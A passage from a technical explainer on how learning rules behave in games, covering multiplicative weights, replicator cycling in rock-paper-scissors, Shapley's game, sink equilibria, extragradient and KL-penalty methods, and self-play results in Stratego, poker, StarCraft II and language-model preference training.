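$$x_i(t+1)=\frac{x_i(t)\,e^{\eta v_i(t)}}{\sum_j x_j(t)\,e^{\eta v_j(t)}},$$

where the step size $\eta$ determines how strongly the player reacts. Starting from equal probabilities, this is the same as applying the softmax function to $\eta$ times each action's total payoff so far.

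The regret bound has a short proof. Let $V_i$ be the total payoff of action $i$ after $T$ rounds, and let $W=\sum_i e^{\eta V_i}$. With $n$ actions, $W$ starts at $n$ and ends at least as large as $e^{\eta\max_i V_i}$, because that is one of the terms in the sum. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, each round multiplies $W$ by at most $e^{\eta u+\eta^2/2}$, where $u$ is the player's own average payoff in that round. Taking logarithms and comparing the two bounds gives

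$$R\le\frac{\ln n}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

In 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a step size of 0.015 limits each player's regret to about 148. By the identity above, the exploitability of the average policies is then at most 0.015.

Multiplicative weights belongs to a family of rules called follow-the-regularised-leader. Each rule picks the strategy with the highest total past payoff minus a penalty for extreme strategies. Multiplicative weights uses entropy as the penalty. Fictitious play uses no penalty, which corresponds to an unlimited step size. Softmax policy gradient, which the previous section applied to ties between behaviours, differs from multiplicative weights only in that each action's score also moves in proportion to the action's current probability, so rare actions recover more slowly.

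### The replicator dynamic in rock-paper-scissors

As the step size shrinks to zero, multiplicative weights turns into the replicator dynamic, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

$$\dot x_i=x_i\Big(v_i-\sum_j x_jv_j\Big).$$

An action gains probability when it earns more than the player's average and loses probability when it earns less.

Let a policy play rock-paper-scissors against its own copy, with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$ for rock, paper and scissors. Rock then earns $s-p$, paper $r-s$ and scissors $p-r$, and the policy's average payoff is zero. The rate of change of $\ln r$ is therefore $s-p$, and similarly for the others, so

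$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(r\,p\,s)=(s-p)+(r-s)+(p-r)=0 .$$

The product of the three probabilities never changes. At equilibrium it is $1/27$, or about 0.037, so a policy that starts at $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$, with a product of 0.024, can never reach equilibrium. Instead it cycles forever through all policies with the same product, moving from mostly rock to mostly paper to mostly scissors. At the starting point, a player who always chooses paper wins 0.4 per game on average. This exploitability stays between about 0.20 and 0.42 throughout the cycle, so no stopping time gives a good policy.

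The average policy over a full turn is still exactly the equilibrium. After one turn, $\ln r$ returns to its starting value, so its rate of change, $s-p$, averages zero over the turn. Paper and scissors therefore have the same average probability. The same argument for $\ln p$ shows that rock and scissors do too, so all three averages are one third.

### Recurrence in zero-sum games

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that this behaviour extends beyond rock-paper-scissors to every two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. In continuous time, from almost every starting point, the players' strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely many times. The path need not repeat exactly, though it does in rock-paper-scissors. Because the strategies keep returning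 to near their starting point, they cannot converge to any other point.

The proof combines two facts. One is that a certain quantity stays constant. Let $x^*$ and $y^*$ be the equilibrium strategies. For the replicator dynamic the quantity is

$$G=-\sum_i x_i^*\ln x_i-\sum_j y_j^*\ln y_j ,$$

which is smallest at the equilibrium and becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero. Differentiating and using the replicator equation gives

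$$\frac{dG}{dt}=x^{\top}Ay^*-x^{*\top}Ay .$$

When the equilibrium uses every action, each of a player's actions earns the value of the game against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. Both terms on the right therefore equal that value, so their difference is zero. In the rock-paper-scissors example, $G$ is constant exactly when the product $rps$ is constant.

The other fact is that learning preserves volume when points are plotted by the differences between the actions' total payoffs. A small cloud of starting points can change shape as the players learn, but its volume stays the same because an action's payoff depends on the opponent's strategy and not on the player's own. Since $G$ is constant, the cloud also stays within a bounded region. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a flow that preserves volume in a bounded region repeatedly brings almost every point back close to its start.

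Mertikopoulos and colleagues found that if no equilibrium uses every action, the players first give up the actions that no equilibrium uses and then keep shifting among the rest. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth action that lost double stakes to the other three, its probability would fall to zero while rock, paper and scissors went on cycling. A policy can therefore improve steadily against weak opponents and still never settle on how to play against strong ones. The learning rule is sure to converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in which no player randomizes.

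The averages become hard to exploit in all these cases. In continuous time, a player's total regret never exceeds a constant ($\ln n$ for the replicator dynamic with equal starting probabilities), so the exploitability of the averages falls at least as fast as $1/T$.

### Fixed steps move the policy outwards

Real training takes steps of finite size, and this makes the current policy worse. One multiplicative-weights step in rock-paper-scissors against an identical copy changes the product of the probabilities by

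$$\Delta\ln(r\,p\,s)=-3\ln\sum_i x_ie^{\eta v_i}.$$

The exponential function curves upwards, so the sum on the right is at least $e^{\eta\sum_i x_iv_i}=1$, with equality only at equilibrium. Every other step therefore lowers the product and moves the policy outwards. From $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$ with a step size of 0.1, the first step lowers the product by about 0.1%. At that rate it would halve in about 720 steps.

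*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that this happens in all two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, unless the players start exactly at that equilibrium. The strategies move towards the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. The result also holds if the players use different step sizes, shrink them over time, or use other rules from the same family. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) finds the same drift for every constant step size, although some researchers had expected the discrete rule to behave like the replicator dynamic.

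Fictitious play has the same problem. In the table above, multiplying the exploitability of the average by the number of rounds gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 at the ends of the six runs. By the regret identity, this product is half the players' combined regret. It grows by 1 with each run because the players switch only after another action has moved ahead. With infinitely small steps, they would switch as soon as the actions tied, and Lazarsfeld and colleagues note that the combined regret would then stay constant. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) traces the resulting $1/T$ rate for the averages to work by Harris in 1998.

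The averages can still converge when the policies drift outward. With a step size of 0.1, the regret bound for multiplicative weights limits the exploitability of the averages to $0.05 + 11/T$, even as the current policy moves towards long stretches of playing one action almost all the time. For gradient steps in games with two actions per player, *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proved that regret per round falls to zero with a fixed step size, and the proof uses the fact that the strategies move away from equilibrium.

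For two-player zero-sum games, these results contradict the equilibrium prediction and support the mixture prediction, as long as the mixture covers the whole run. Such a mixture includes the poor early policies. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, point out that solvers for large games often give later policies more weight, which can lower exploitability much faster. They also prove that the final policy itself converges to equilibrium under some modified rules.

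### Shapley's game: averages that never settle

In 1964, Lloyd Shapley showed that the averages can fail too once the game is no longer zero-sum. In a simple version of his game, each player has three actions. Each entry gives the row player's payoff first:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

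The row player wins by matching the column player's number, and the column player wins by being one ahead, with 1 counting as one ahead of 3. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each number with equal probability.

Suppose both players use fictitious play, start with action 1 and break ties by repeating their last action. The column player moves on to 2, the row player follows, the column player moves on to 3, and so on around a cycle of six outcomes. The players spend 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44, 66, 98 and 145 rounds on successive outcomes. In the long run, each stay is about 1.47 times as long as the one before. Each stay therefore makes up about a third of the history by the time it ends, so the averages keep cycling too. In rock-paper-scissors, each stay was only a fixed number of rounds longer than the one before, so its share of the history shrank towards zero.

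The column player chose action 3 in 61% of these 427 rounds. Always choosing row 3 would earn 0.61 per round against the column player's average strategy, but the row player's average strategy earns only 0.38.

Neither player has much regret, however. The row player has won 257 rounds and would have won 262 with the best fixed action. The column player has won 170 and would have won 176. Regret is low because the players' choices are correlated: the row player tends to choose 3 in the same rounds as the column player. Drawing each player's action independently from the averages destroys this correlation. In a general game, low regret only guarantees that the joint record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of actions from which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action. This condition is weak enough that some distributions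 satisfy it even though they consist entirely of actions that are worse than another action whatever the opponent does.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, describe how widely this pattern occurs. Under both fictitious play and the replicator dynamic, play that starts near the equilibrium of Shapley's game spirals away from it and ends up on the six-outcome cycle. On a stable cycle of four outcomes, as in matching pennies, fictitious play's averages still approach an equilibrium. Krishna and Sjöström had earlier shown that the averages do not approach one on longer cycles in two-player games whose equilibrium uses every action.

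Players can earn more by cycling than they would at equilibrium. In each round of Shapley's cycle, one of the two players wins, so together they earn 1 per round, compared with two thirds at equilibrium. In a three-player game due to Jordan, which also produces a six-outcome cycle, the advantage over equilibrium can be arbitrarily large.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Shapley's example left open whether a better rule would reach equilibrium in every game. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) showed that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in all games, even among games with exactly one equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoff functions. This is a large class, and it includes learners that see only their own rewards.

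Their theorem covers deterministic rules in which the next change depends on the current strategies. In a follow-up, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that its conclusion need not hold when players experiment randomly and have some memory. If a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, players who remember only the last two rounds can find one with probability 1. But random search may take impractically long in a large game.

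The theorem is also compatible with rules that converge in all two-player zero-sum games. In these games, each player's payoff function is the negative of the opponent's, so a player who knows their own also knows the opponent's, and uncoupledness is no real restriction.

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), published in PNAS in 2023, Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove proved a different kind of limit. Without assuming that rules are uncoupled, they showed that for some games no rule, in continuous or discrete time, has exactly the Nash equilibria as its long-run outcomes. Their result rules out only convergence to the complete set of equilibria. As *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) explains, a trivial rule that moves straight to one chosen equilibrium reaches it in every game from every starting point. The known counterexample is also a degenerate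 game, in which small changes to the payoffs would remove the difficulty. The 2026 paper therefore argues that the real obstacle to a natural rule for all games is the computation needed to find an equilibrium. That obstacle is much smaller in two-player zero-sum games, because linear programming finds an equilibrium efficiently.

### Predicting a set of strategies instead of a point

If learning often fails to end at an equilibrium, one alternative is to predict the region where it stays. Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed in 2019 that a game's outcome should be whatever its learning dynamics lead to, and that a simple graph might approximate this outcome.

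The response graph, also called the preference graph, has one node for each combination of the players' actions. Biggar and Shames (2025, *Preference graphs*) draw an arrow between two combinations if they differ in only one player's action, and the arrow points to the one that player prefers. The arrows don't show how strong the preference is. A sink equilibrium is a group of nodes in which every node can be reached from every other by following arrows, and from which no arrow leads out. A single node with no outgoing arrows is an equilibrium without randomisation. Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium.

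If the three outcomes in Shapley's game that give both players a payoff of zero are changed to give both a slightly negative payoff, the six-outcome cycle becomes the game's only sink equilibrium, which matches where fictitious play ends up.

An attractor is a set of strategies that all nearby starting points approach and that contains no smaller set with this property. Every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium. Biggar and Shames conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium and that each sink equilibrium lies in an attractor. In a stronger version of the conjecture, an attractor consists of exactly those mixed strategies that give positive probability only to combinations in its sink equilibrium.

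*Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) disproved both. An arrow in the graph represents a change by one player, but learners all change at once. Suppose two players are at a combination inside a sink equilibrium, and either could gain by switching alone. Either switch alone would keep them inside the sink equilibrium, but switching together would take them outside it. When both start to switch, they put some probability on the outside combination, so their strategies leave the predicted region.

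Their three-player counterexample shows how learning can even move from one sink equilibrium to another. Two of the players have three actions and the third has two, but the movement happens in a part of the game where each player uses only two. Suppose all three play the second of these with the same probability $w$. Under the replicator dynamic,

$$\dot w=w(1-w)(2w-1)^2 ,$$

which is never negative. Players who start near $w=0$ move towards $w=\tfrac12$, and the slightest push beyond that point takes them on to $w=1$. The combinations at $w=0$ and $w=1$ belong to different sink equilibria, and no path of arrows leads from one to the other. Any attractor that contains the first must therefore contain the second, so these two sink equilibria share a single attractor. A more complicated construction shows that the same can happen with two players.

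The prediction does hold under a condition called pseudoconvexity. The condition applies to every part of a two-player game in which each player has two actions and exactly three of the four combinations belong to the sink equilibrium. One of those three differs from the excluded combination in both players' actions, and the two players' gains from switching away from it must sum to zero or less. If every such part meets the condition, the sink equilibrium gives the attractor exactly. The condition takes little computation to check in a game small enough to write out, and all two-player zero-sum games satisfy it. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) added that whenever a sink equilibrium is a simple cycle, as in Shapley's and Jordan's games, it gives an attractor whatever the sizes of the payoffs.

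*What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) extended the study to the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family. If a set of action combinations is stable, no player can gain by leaving it. The reverse does not always hold. In one three-player game, no player gains by leaving a certain set, but learning still drifts away from it. The paper also presents four games that have the same response graph and differ in a single payoff, yet learning converges to different regions in them. To predict where learning leads in such games, a developer would need to know the sizes of the rewards as well as which outcomes each player prefers.

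In rock-paper-scissors, the set prediction is correct but rules out nothing. When one player has rock and the other has scissors, the player with scissors prefers to switch to paper, the other then prefers scissors, and so on through all six combinations in which someone wins. A losing player also gains by switching to a tie, and from a tie either player gains by switching to a win. These profitable switches connect all nine combinations, so the only sink equilibrium is the whole game. The same is true of every two-player zero-sum game whose unique equilibrium uses all actions. Abbadi and colleagues prove that learning in such a game has no attractor smaller than the entire space of strategies. The product $rps$ is far more informative, because it confines the replicator dynamic to a single closed curve.

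The set is more useful when some actions are clearly bad. In the version of rock-paper-scissors with the fourth action that loses double, the sink equilibrium consists of the original nine combinations and correctly excludes the fourth action. In other games the set is too large. Biggar and Papadimitriou give an example with two actions for one player and three for the other, in which the graph again connects all the combinations of actions, but the replicator dynamic eliminates one of the three actions from every starting point that gives all actions some probability.

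For neural networks, the graph over all policies is too large to write down, but a developer can use a cross-play matrix to build a graph over saved checkpoints, with an arrow from each checkpoint to any that beats it. In the first section's invented example, the only sink equilibrium of the steady run is the last checkpoint, C4, while that of the cycling run contains all four checkpoints. A developer can use this graph to find the cycle without computing an equilibrium mixture, but it gives no probabilities for choosing among the checkpoints, so a developer who wants an unexploitable mixture still has to solve for one.

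## Learning rules that bring the final policy to equilibrium

A developer who has found an unexploitable mixture must store every policy in it. The alternative is to change the learning rule so that the last policy approaches equilibrium. Two ways of doing this are well studied in two-player zero-sum games. Players can respond to the opponent's predicted next policy instead of its current one, or they can be penalized for moving away from a reference policy.

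### Extragradient and optimistic steps

In the game $f(x,y)=xy$, each player responds to the opponent's current position, but the opponent moves at the same time. An extragradient step allows for this. Both players first compute a trial step,

$$\hat x = x-\eta y,\qquad \hat y = y+\eta x,$$

and then go back and take the real step with the gradient from the trial point:

$$x' = x-\eta\hat y = x-\eta y-\eta^2x,\qquad y' = y+\eta\hat x = y+\eta x-\eta^2y.$$

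The last term in each formula, which an ordinary gradient step lacks, pulls the player towards the equilibrium at zero. Squaring both formulas and adding them gives $x'^2+y'^2=(1-\eta^2+\eta^4)(x^2+y^2)$, so the distance to the equilibrium shrinks for every step size below 1. The runs below start at $x=1$, $y=0$, as before.

| Steps | Distance, ordinary steps of 0.1 | Distance, extragradient steps of 0.1 | Distance, extragradient steps of 0.5 |
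|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 1.64 | 0.61 | 0.00003 |

With steps of 0.5, the players converge about as fast as they did when descending a shared loss with steps of 0.1. Ordinary steps of 0.5 would move them 12% farther from equilibrium each time.

An extragradient step needs two gradient computations. The optimistic gradient method needs only one, because it estimates the opponent's next position from the last two:

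$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,(2y_t-y_{t-1}),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\,(2x_t-x_{t-1}).$$

If $y$ keeps moving as it just did, its next value will be $2y_t-y_{t-1}$. A hundred optimistic steps of size 0.1 also reduce the distance to 0.61. Korpelevich published the extragradient method in 1976 and Popov published the optimistic method in 1980, long before anyone used them to train networks.

Both ideas carry over to multiplicative weights. The optimistic version simply counts the latest payoffs twice. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, studied an extragradient version with different step sizes for the trial and the real step. If $v_i(y)$ is the payoff of action $i$ against $y$, player 1's updates are

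$$\hat x_i\propto x_i\,e^{\xi v_i(y)},\qquad x_i'\propto x_i\,e^{\eta v_i(\hat y)}.$$

They make $\xi$ large, so that the trial step comes close to a best response, and keep $\eta$ small. They proved that in games with a single equilibrium, exploitability eventually falls by a constant factor per step if $\eta$ is small enough, although the factor depends on the game and can be close to 1. They also proved that this rule does not guarantee low regret, so the previous section's argument about averages does not explain why the rule works.

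### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

The other repair uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\sum_i\pi_i\ln\frac{\pi_i}{\rho_i}.$$

It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, introduced magnetic mirror descent, in which each player chooses the next policy by solving

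$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\ \sum_i\pi_i q_i-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

Here $q_i$ is the current payoff of action $i$. The term with $\alpha$ penalises distance from a reference policy $\rho$, and the last term limits the size of the step. The solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\big(\pi_t\,\rho^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q}\big)^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

Without the penalty ($\alpha=0$), this is multiplicative weights.

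Rock-paper-scissors shows how the penalty turns a cycle into an inward spiral. With very small steps and no penalty, the product $rps$ of the three probabilities never changes. Now let the reference $u$ be the uniform policy, so that action $i$ in effect earns $v_i-\alpha\ln(3x_i)$. Repeating the earlier calculation with these payoffs gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(r\,p\,s)=3\alpha\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(u,x)+\mathrm{KL}(x,u)\big].$$

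The right-hand side is positive everywhere except at the uniform policy. The product therefore rises until it reaches its maximum of $1/27$ at the equilibrium.

One can also put the penalty into the reward, as *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) did. Player 1 then receives

$$\tilde r_1=r_1-\alpha\ln\frac{\pi_1(a_1)}{\rho_1(a_1)}+\alpha\ln\frac{\pi_2(a_2)}{\rho_2(a_2)},$$

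and player 2 receives the negative of this, so the game remains zero-sum.

### The modified game

The penalty did no harm in rock-paper-scissors because the reference was already the equilibrium. When the reference is not the equilibrium, which is the usual case, training converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included rather than the original game.

Take a skewed version of matching pennies. Player 1 wins 3 if both coins show heads and 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 if they differ. At equilibrium, each player shows heads one third of the time. Suppose the reference for both players is a fair coin, which has an exploitability of 0.5. If $p$ and $q$ are the two players' probabilities of heads, the equilibrium of the modified game satisfies

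$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{6q-2}{\alpha},\qquad \ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{2-6p}{\alpha}.$$

The table gives the solutions for two penalty strengths. It also shows what happens if the players replace the reference with the solution they just reached and solve the modified game again.

| Penalty $\alpha$ | Times the reference has moved | $p$ | $q$ | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.466 | 0.311 | 0.155 |
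| 1 | 1 | 0.369 | 0.267 | 0.103 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.334 | 0.344 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.346 | 0.323 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 0.002 |

With a fixed reference, no amount of further training lowers the exploitability below 0.155 for the strong penalty or 0.023 for the weak one.

The weak penalty gives a less exploitable policy but takes longer to reach it. For magnetic mirror descent, the KL divergence between the modified equilibrium and the current policy shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\eta\alpha$ per step if $\eta\le\alpha/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest payoff in absolute value, here 3. This bound guarantees a thousandfold reduction after about 66 steps with the strong penalty and 6,200 with the weak one. Six rounds with the strong penalty therefore take about 400 steps, and they reach the same exploitability as one 6,200-step round with the weak penalty.

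Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, proved that moving the reference leads to an equilibrium of the original game. Let $\rho$ be the players' combined reference, $z$ the equilibrium of the modified game and $z^*$ an equilibrium of the original game. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(z^*,\rho)\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}(z^*,z)+\mathrm{KL}(z,\rho).$$

The last term is positive unless the policies stayed at the reference, which happens only if the reference is itself an equilibrium. Each move therefore brings the reference strictly closer to $z^*$. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability.

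A developer could also shrink the penalty gradually. Yu and colleagues kept it constant in their experiments and found that exploitability was lowest at intermediate strengths. Noise in the updates disrupted convergence when the penalty was too weak. A penalty that was too strong kept the policy away from equilibrium if the reference was fixed, and made progress too slow for the available compute if the reference moved.

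### How fast the last policy can converge

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the known convergence rates for players who learn the exact payoff of every action against the opponent's current strategy. With extragradient and optimistic gradient steps, the exploitability of the last policy after $T$ rounds falls as $T^{-1/2}$, the best rate these methods can guarantee across all games. Optimistic multiplicative weights also converges, but in some games its last policy takes arbitrarily long to get close to equilibrium.

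Cai and colleagues then found a general way to turn a rule whose averages converge into one whose last policy converges. Each player runs the old rule privately and plays the average of its strategies so far. The difficulty is that the old rule needs to know how each action does against the opponent's newest private strategy, and the player only sees how it does against the opponent's average. If payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, subtraction recovers the missing number:

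$$v_i(y_t)=t\,v_i(\bar y_t)-(t-1)\,v_i(\bar y_{t-1}).$$

Applying this to optimistic multiplicative weights with $d$ actions gives a last policy whose exploitability falls as $(\log d)/T$. The guarantee holds at every round, not just at a final round chosen in advance. Any low-regret rule can meet that weaker guarantee by playing its average policy in the final round.

The subtraction also magnifies errors, so an error of 0.01 in each payoff can become an error of 20 in the result in round 1,000. When players see only the payoff of the action they took (bandit feedback), the method has to estimate the other payoffs, and its rate drops to $T^{-1/5}$.

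*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a limit that Fiegel and colleagues had proved for bandit feedback, where players see only their own actions and payoffs. After $T$ rounds, no method's last policy can converge faster than $T^{-1/3}$ in expectation or $T^{-1/4}$ with high probability, although averages can reach $T^{-1/2}$. A player can learn whether a policy is exploitable only by trying the exploits, and some of those are bad moves. Averages can still converge despite occasional bad rounds, but convergence of the last policy requires playing well in every round. Hait and colleagues proved that players who also see the opponent's action can reach $T^{-1/2}$ with high probability. Their method keeps an estimate of the payoff table and solves a penalised version of the game, updating the policy only about $\log T$ times.

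| What each player sees | Policy measured | Rate | Factor by which rounds must grow to cut exploitability tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact payoff of every action | Last | $T^{-1}$ | 10 |
| Own payoff only | Average | $T^{-1/2}$ | 100 |
| Own payoff only | Last, with high probability | $T^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 |
| Own payoff and opponent's action | Last, with high probability | $T^{-1/2}$ | 100 |

All these results assume a payoff table small enough to store, and payoffs that are either exact or correct on average. Neither assumption holds when training large networks. A network uses the same weights in many situations, so an update that improves play in one can worsen it in another. A second network usually estimates the value of the first network's moves, and its errors need not average out. The first network also has no exact way to play the average of its past strategies. Yu and colleagues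 therefore claim no guarantee for the neural version of their method. This version measures the penalty separately in each situation and moves the reference after a fixed number of updates, even if the modified game has not been solved.

### Stratego, poker and other large games

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, the first large system to use a moving reference. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. DeepNash's training method, R-NaD, uses the reward form of the penalty. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon.

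Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that this result overstated DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and the opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

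Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Ataraxos keeps its reference fixed and gradually reduces the penalty and the size of the updates together, which damps the cycling. When the researchers reduced the penalty too quickly, the policy improved fast at first but soon lost most of its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. Reducing it too slowly left the policy weak.

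Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. This makes the match better evidence of low exploitability than a series of one-off games, but 20 games against one person are a much weaker test than a trained exploiter. Ataraxos also searched before each move, so the result reflects both the search and the trained policy. In Barrage, a variant with eight pieces per player, the policy without search beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it won 31 and lost 14, with 5 draws.

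In five games small enough for exact measurement, Rudolph and colleagues found that standard policy-gradient methods, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), matched or beat R-NaD and three methods designed around best responses or regret. The standard methods, like magnetic mirror descent, reward randomness and limit the size of each update. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found PPO weak partly because they used the small randomness bonuses that suit single-player tasks. However, four of the five games were similar to one another, and each run had only 10 million steps.

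Yu and colleagues combined PPO with a moving reference. Their method beat magnetic mirror descent with a fixed reference in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, but the difference in Battleship and Liar's Dice was within the noise. In the larger games, replacing R-NaD's update rule with PPO closed most of the gap between R-NaD and their method, which suggests that the update rule had limited R-NaD's performance more than its handling of the reference had.

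Tuning can matter more than the choice of reference. *GARIP* (2026) uses a running average of past policies as the reference. At default settings in Leduc poker, its final policy had an exploitability of 0.074, compared with 0.23 for R-NaD and 0.55 for magnetic mirror descent. The methods tied when each used its best settings.

Strong play against humans does not require any of these repairs. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with plain policy-gradient self-play, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. They found that a moving average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights. In Stratego, Sokota and colleagues found that such an average did as well or better and varied less between seeds. The three networks whose averaged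 weights produced a maximally exploitable policy in the earlier example were far apart, whereas a moving average mostly combines recent, similar networks. It probably smooths out noise in the updates and would not replace a mixture over a full cycle.

### Preference optimisation of language models

Developers also use these methods to train language models on human preferences. Two copies of a model answer the same prompt, and a judge, usually another model, gives the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. This probability is the payoff, so the game is constant-sum. An equilibrium policy wins at least 50% of comparisons against any other policy, even if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

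*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) tested training methods on a game with three possible answers. The judge preferred b to a and c to b 90% of the time, and a to c 80% of the time. The equilibrium gives a and c probability 4/11 each and b 3/11. Iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO, three established methods, cycled and moved away from this equilibrium. INPO, which adds a penalty with a fixed reference, settled at the equilibrium of the game as modified by the penalty, where the 50% guarantee no longer holds. Only the paper's own method, which moves the reference, reached the original equilibrium. Fixed KL penalties in attacker-defender training have the same limitation as INPO.

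They then trained two language models. With Qwen2.5-7B, where every method used the same penalty strength, the version with a moving reference won 57% of comparisons against iterative IPO and 58% against INPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it won at least 60% against every other trained model, but its penalty also changed during training, so the moving reference may not explain the whole difference. Against the original Llama model, it won 90% of comparisons, while iterative IPO won 94%. An equilibrium policy can do worse than another policy against a weak opponent because it need not exploit that opponent's weaknesses.

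*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applied magnetic mirror descent to safety training of the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B, moving the reference periodically. After three rounds, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers in 79.5% of cases and the starting model's in 9.6%. Keeping the reference fixed gave worse results. A model trained on the same number of prompts without self-play won only 30.1% of comparisons, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting to a fixed opponent. These win rates show improvement over the starting model but do not show that the final model is near equilibrium.

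## How the choice of training opponents shapes the result

A developer can also leave the learning rule alone and change the opponents. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe many self-play methods by one quantity, the probability $\sigma_t(j)$ that the policy trained in round $t$ meets the earlier checkpoint $j$. Naive self-play always picks the latest checkpoint, while fictitious self-play picks every earlier checkpoint equally often:

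$$\sigma_t(j)=\begin{cases}1 & j=t-1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sigma_t(j)=\frac{1}{t-1}\ \text{ for every } j<t .$$

Other rules lie in between, such as drawing uniformly from the most recent half of the checkpoints.

### The latest checkpoint or all past checkpoints

If each round of training finds an exact best response, naive self-play in rock-paper-scissors cycles through the three actions. Its output is the last checkpoint, which is maximally exploitable no matter when training stops.

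Fictitious self-play applies fictitious play to whole policies instead of single actions. By Robinson's theorem, the uniform mixture over all its checkpoints approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The newest checkpoint may not approach equilibrium, because it is a best response to the mixture of earlier checkpoints. A developer who wants the theorem's guarantee therefore has to deploy the uniform mixture.

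Training against past opponents can still improve the newest checkpoint. The best measurements of this come from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build bases and armies in real time and see only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained agents under four rules for choosing opponents, with the same number of steps for each. They rated each agent against a fixed set of test opponents. They also recorded its win rate against the past version of itself that it did worst against, averaged over training.

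| Training opponents | Rating (Elo) | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The agent that trained only against its latest version learned fast but forgot how to beat some of its predecessors. Sampling uniformly from past versions prevented most of the forgetting but slowed learning, because the agent spent many games against opponents it could already beat easily. Training against a mix of the latest version and hard past ones gave a high rating with little forgetting. The comparison covers one map and one pairing of the game's three races, and longer training might have narrowed the gap in ratings.

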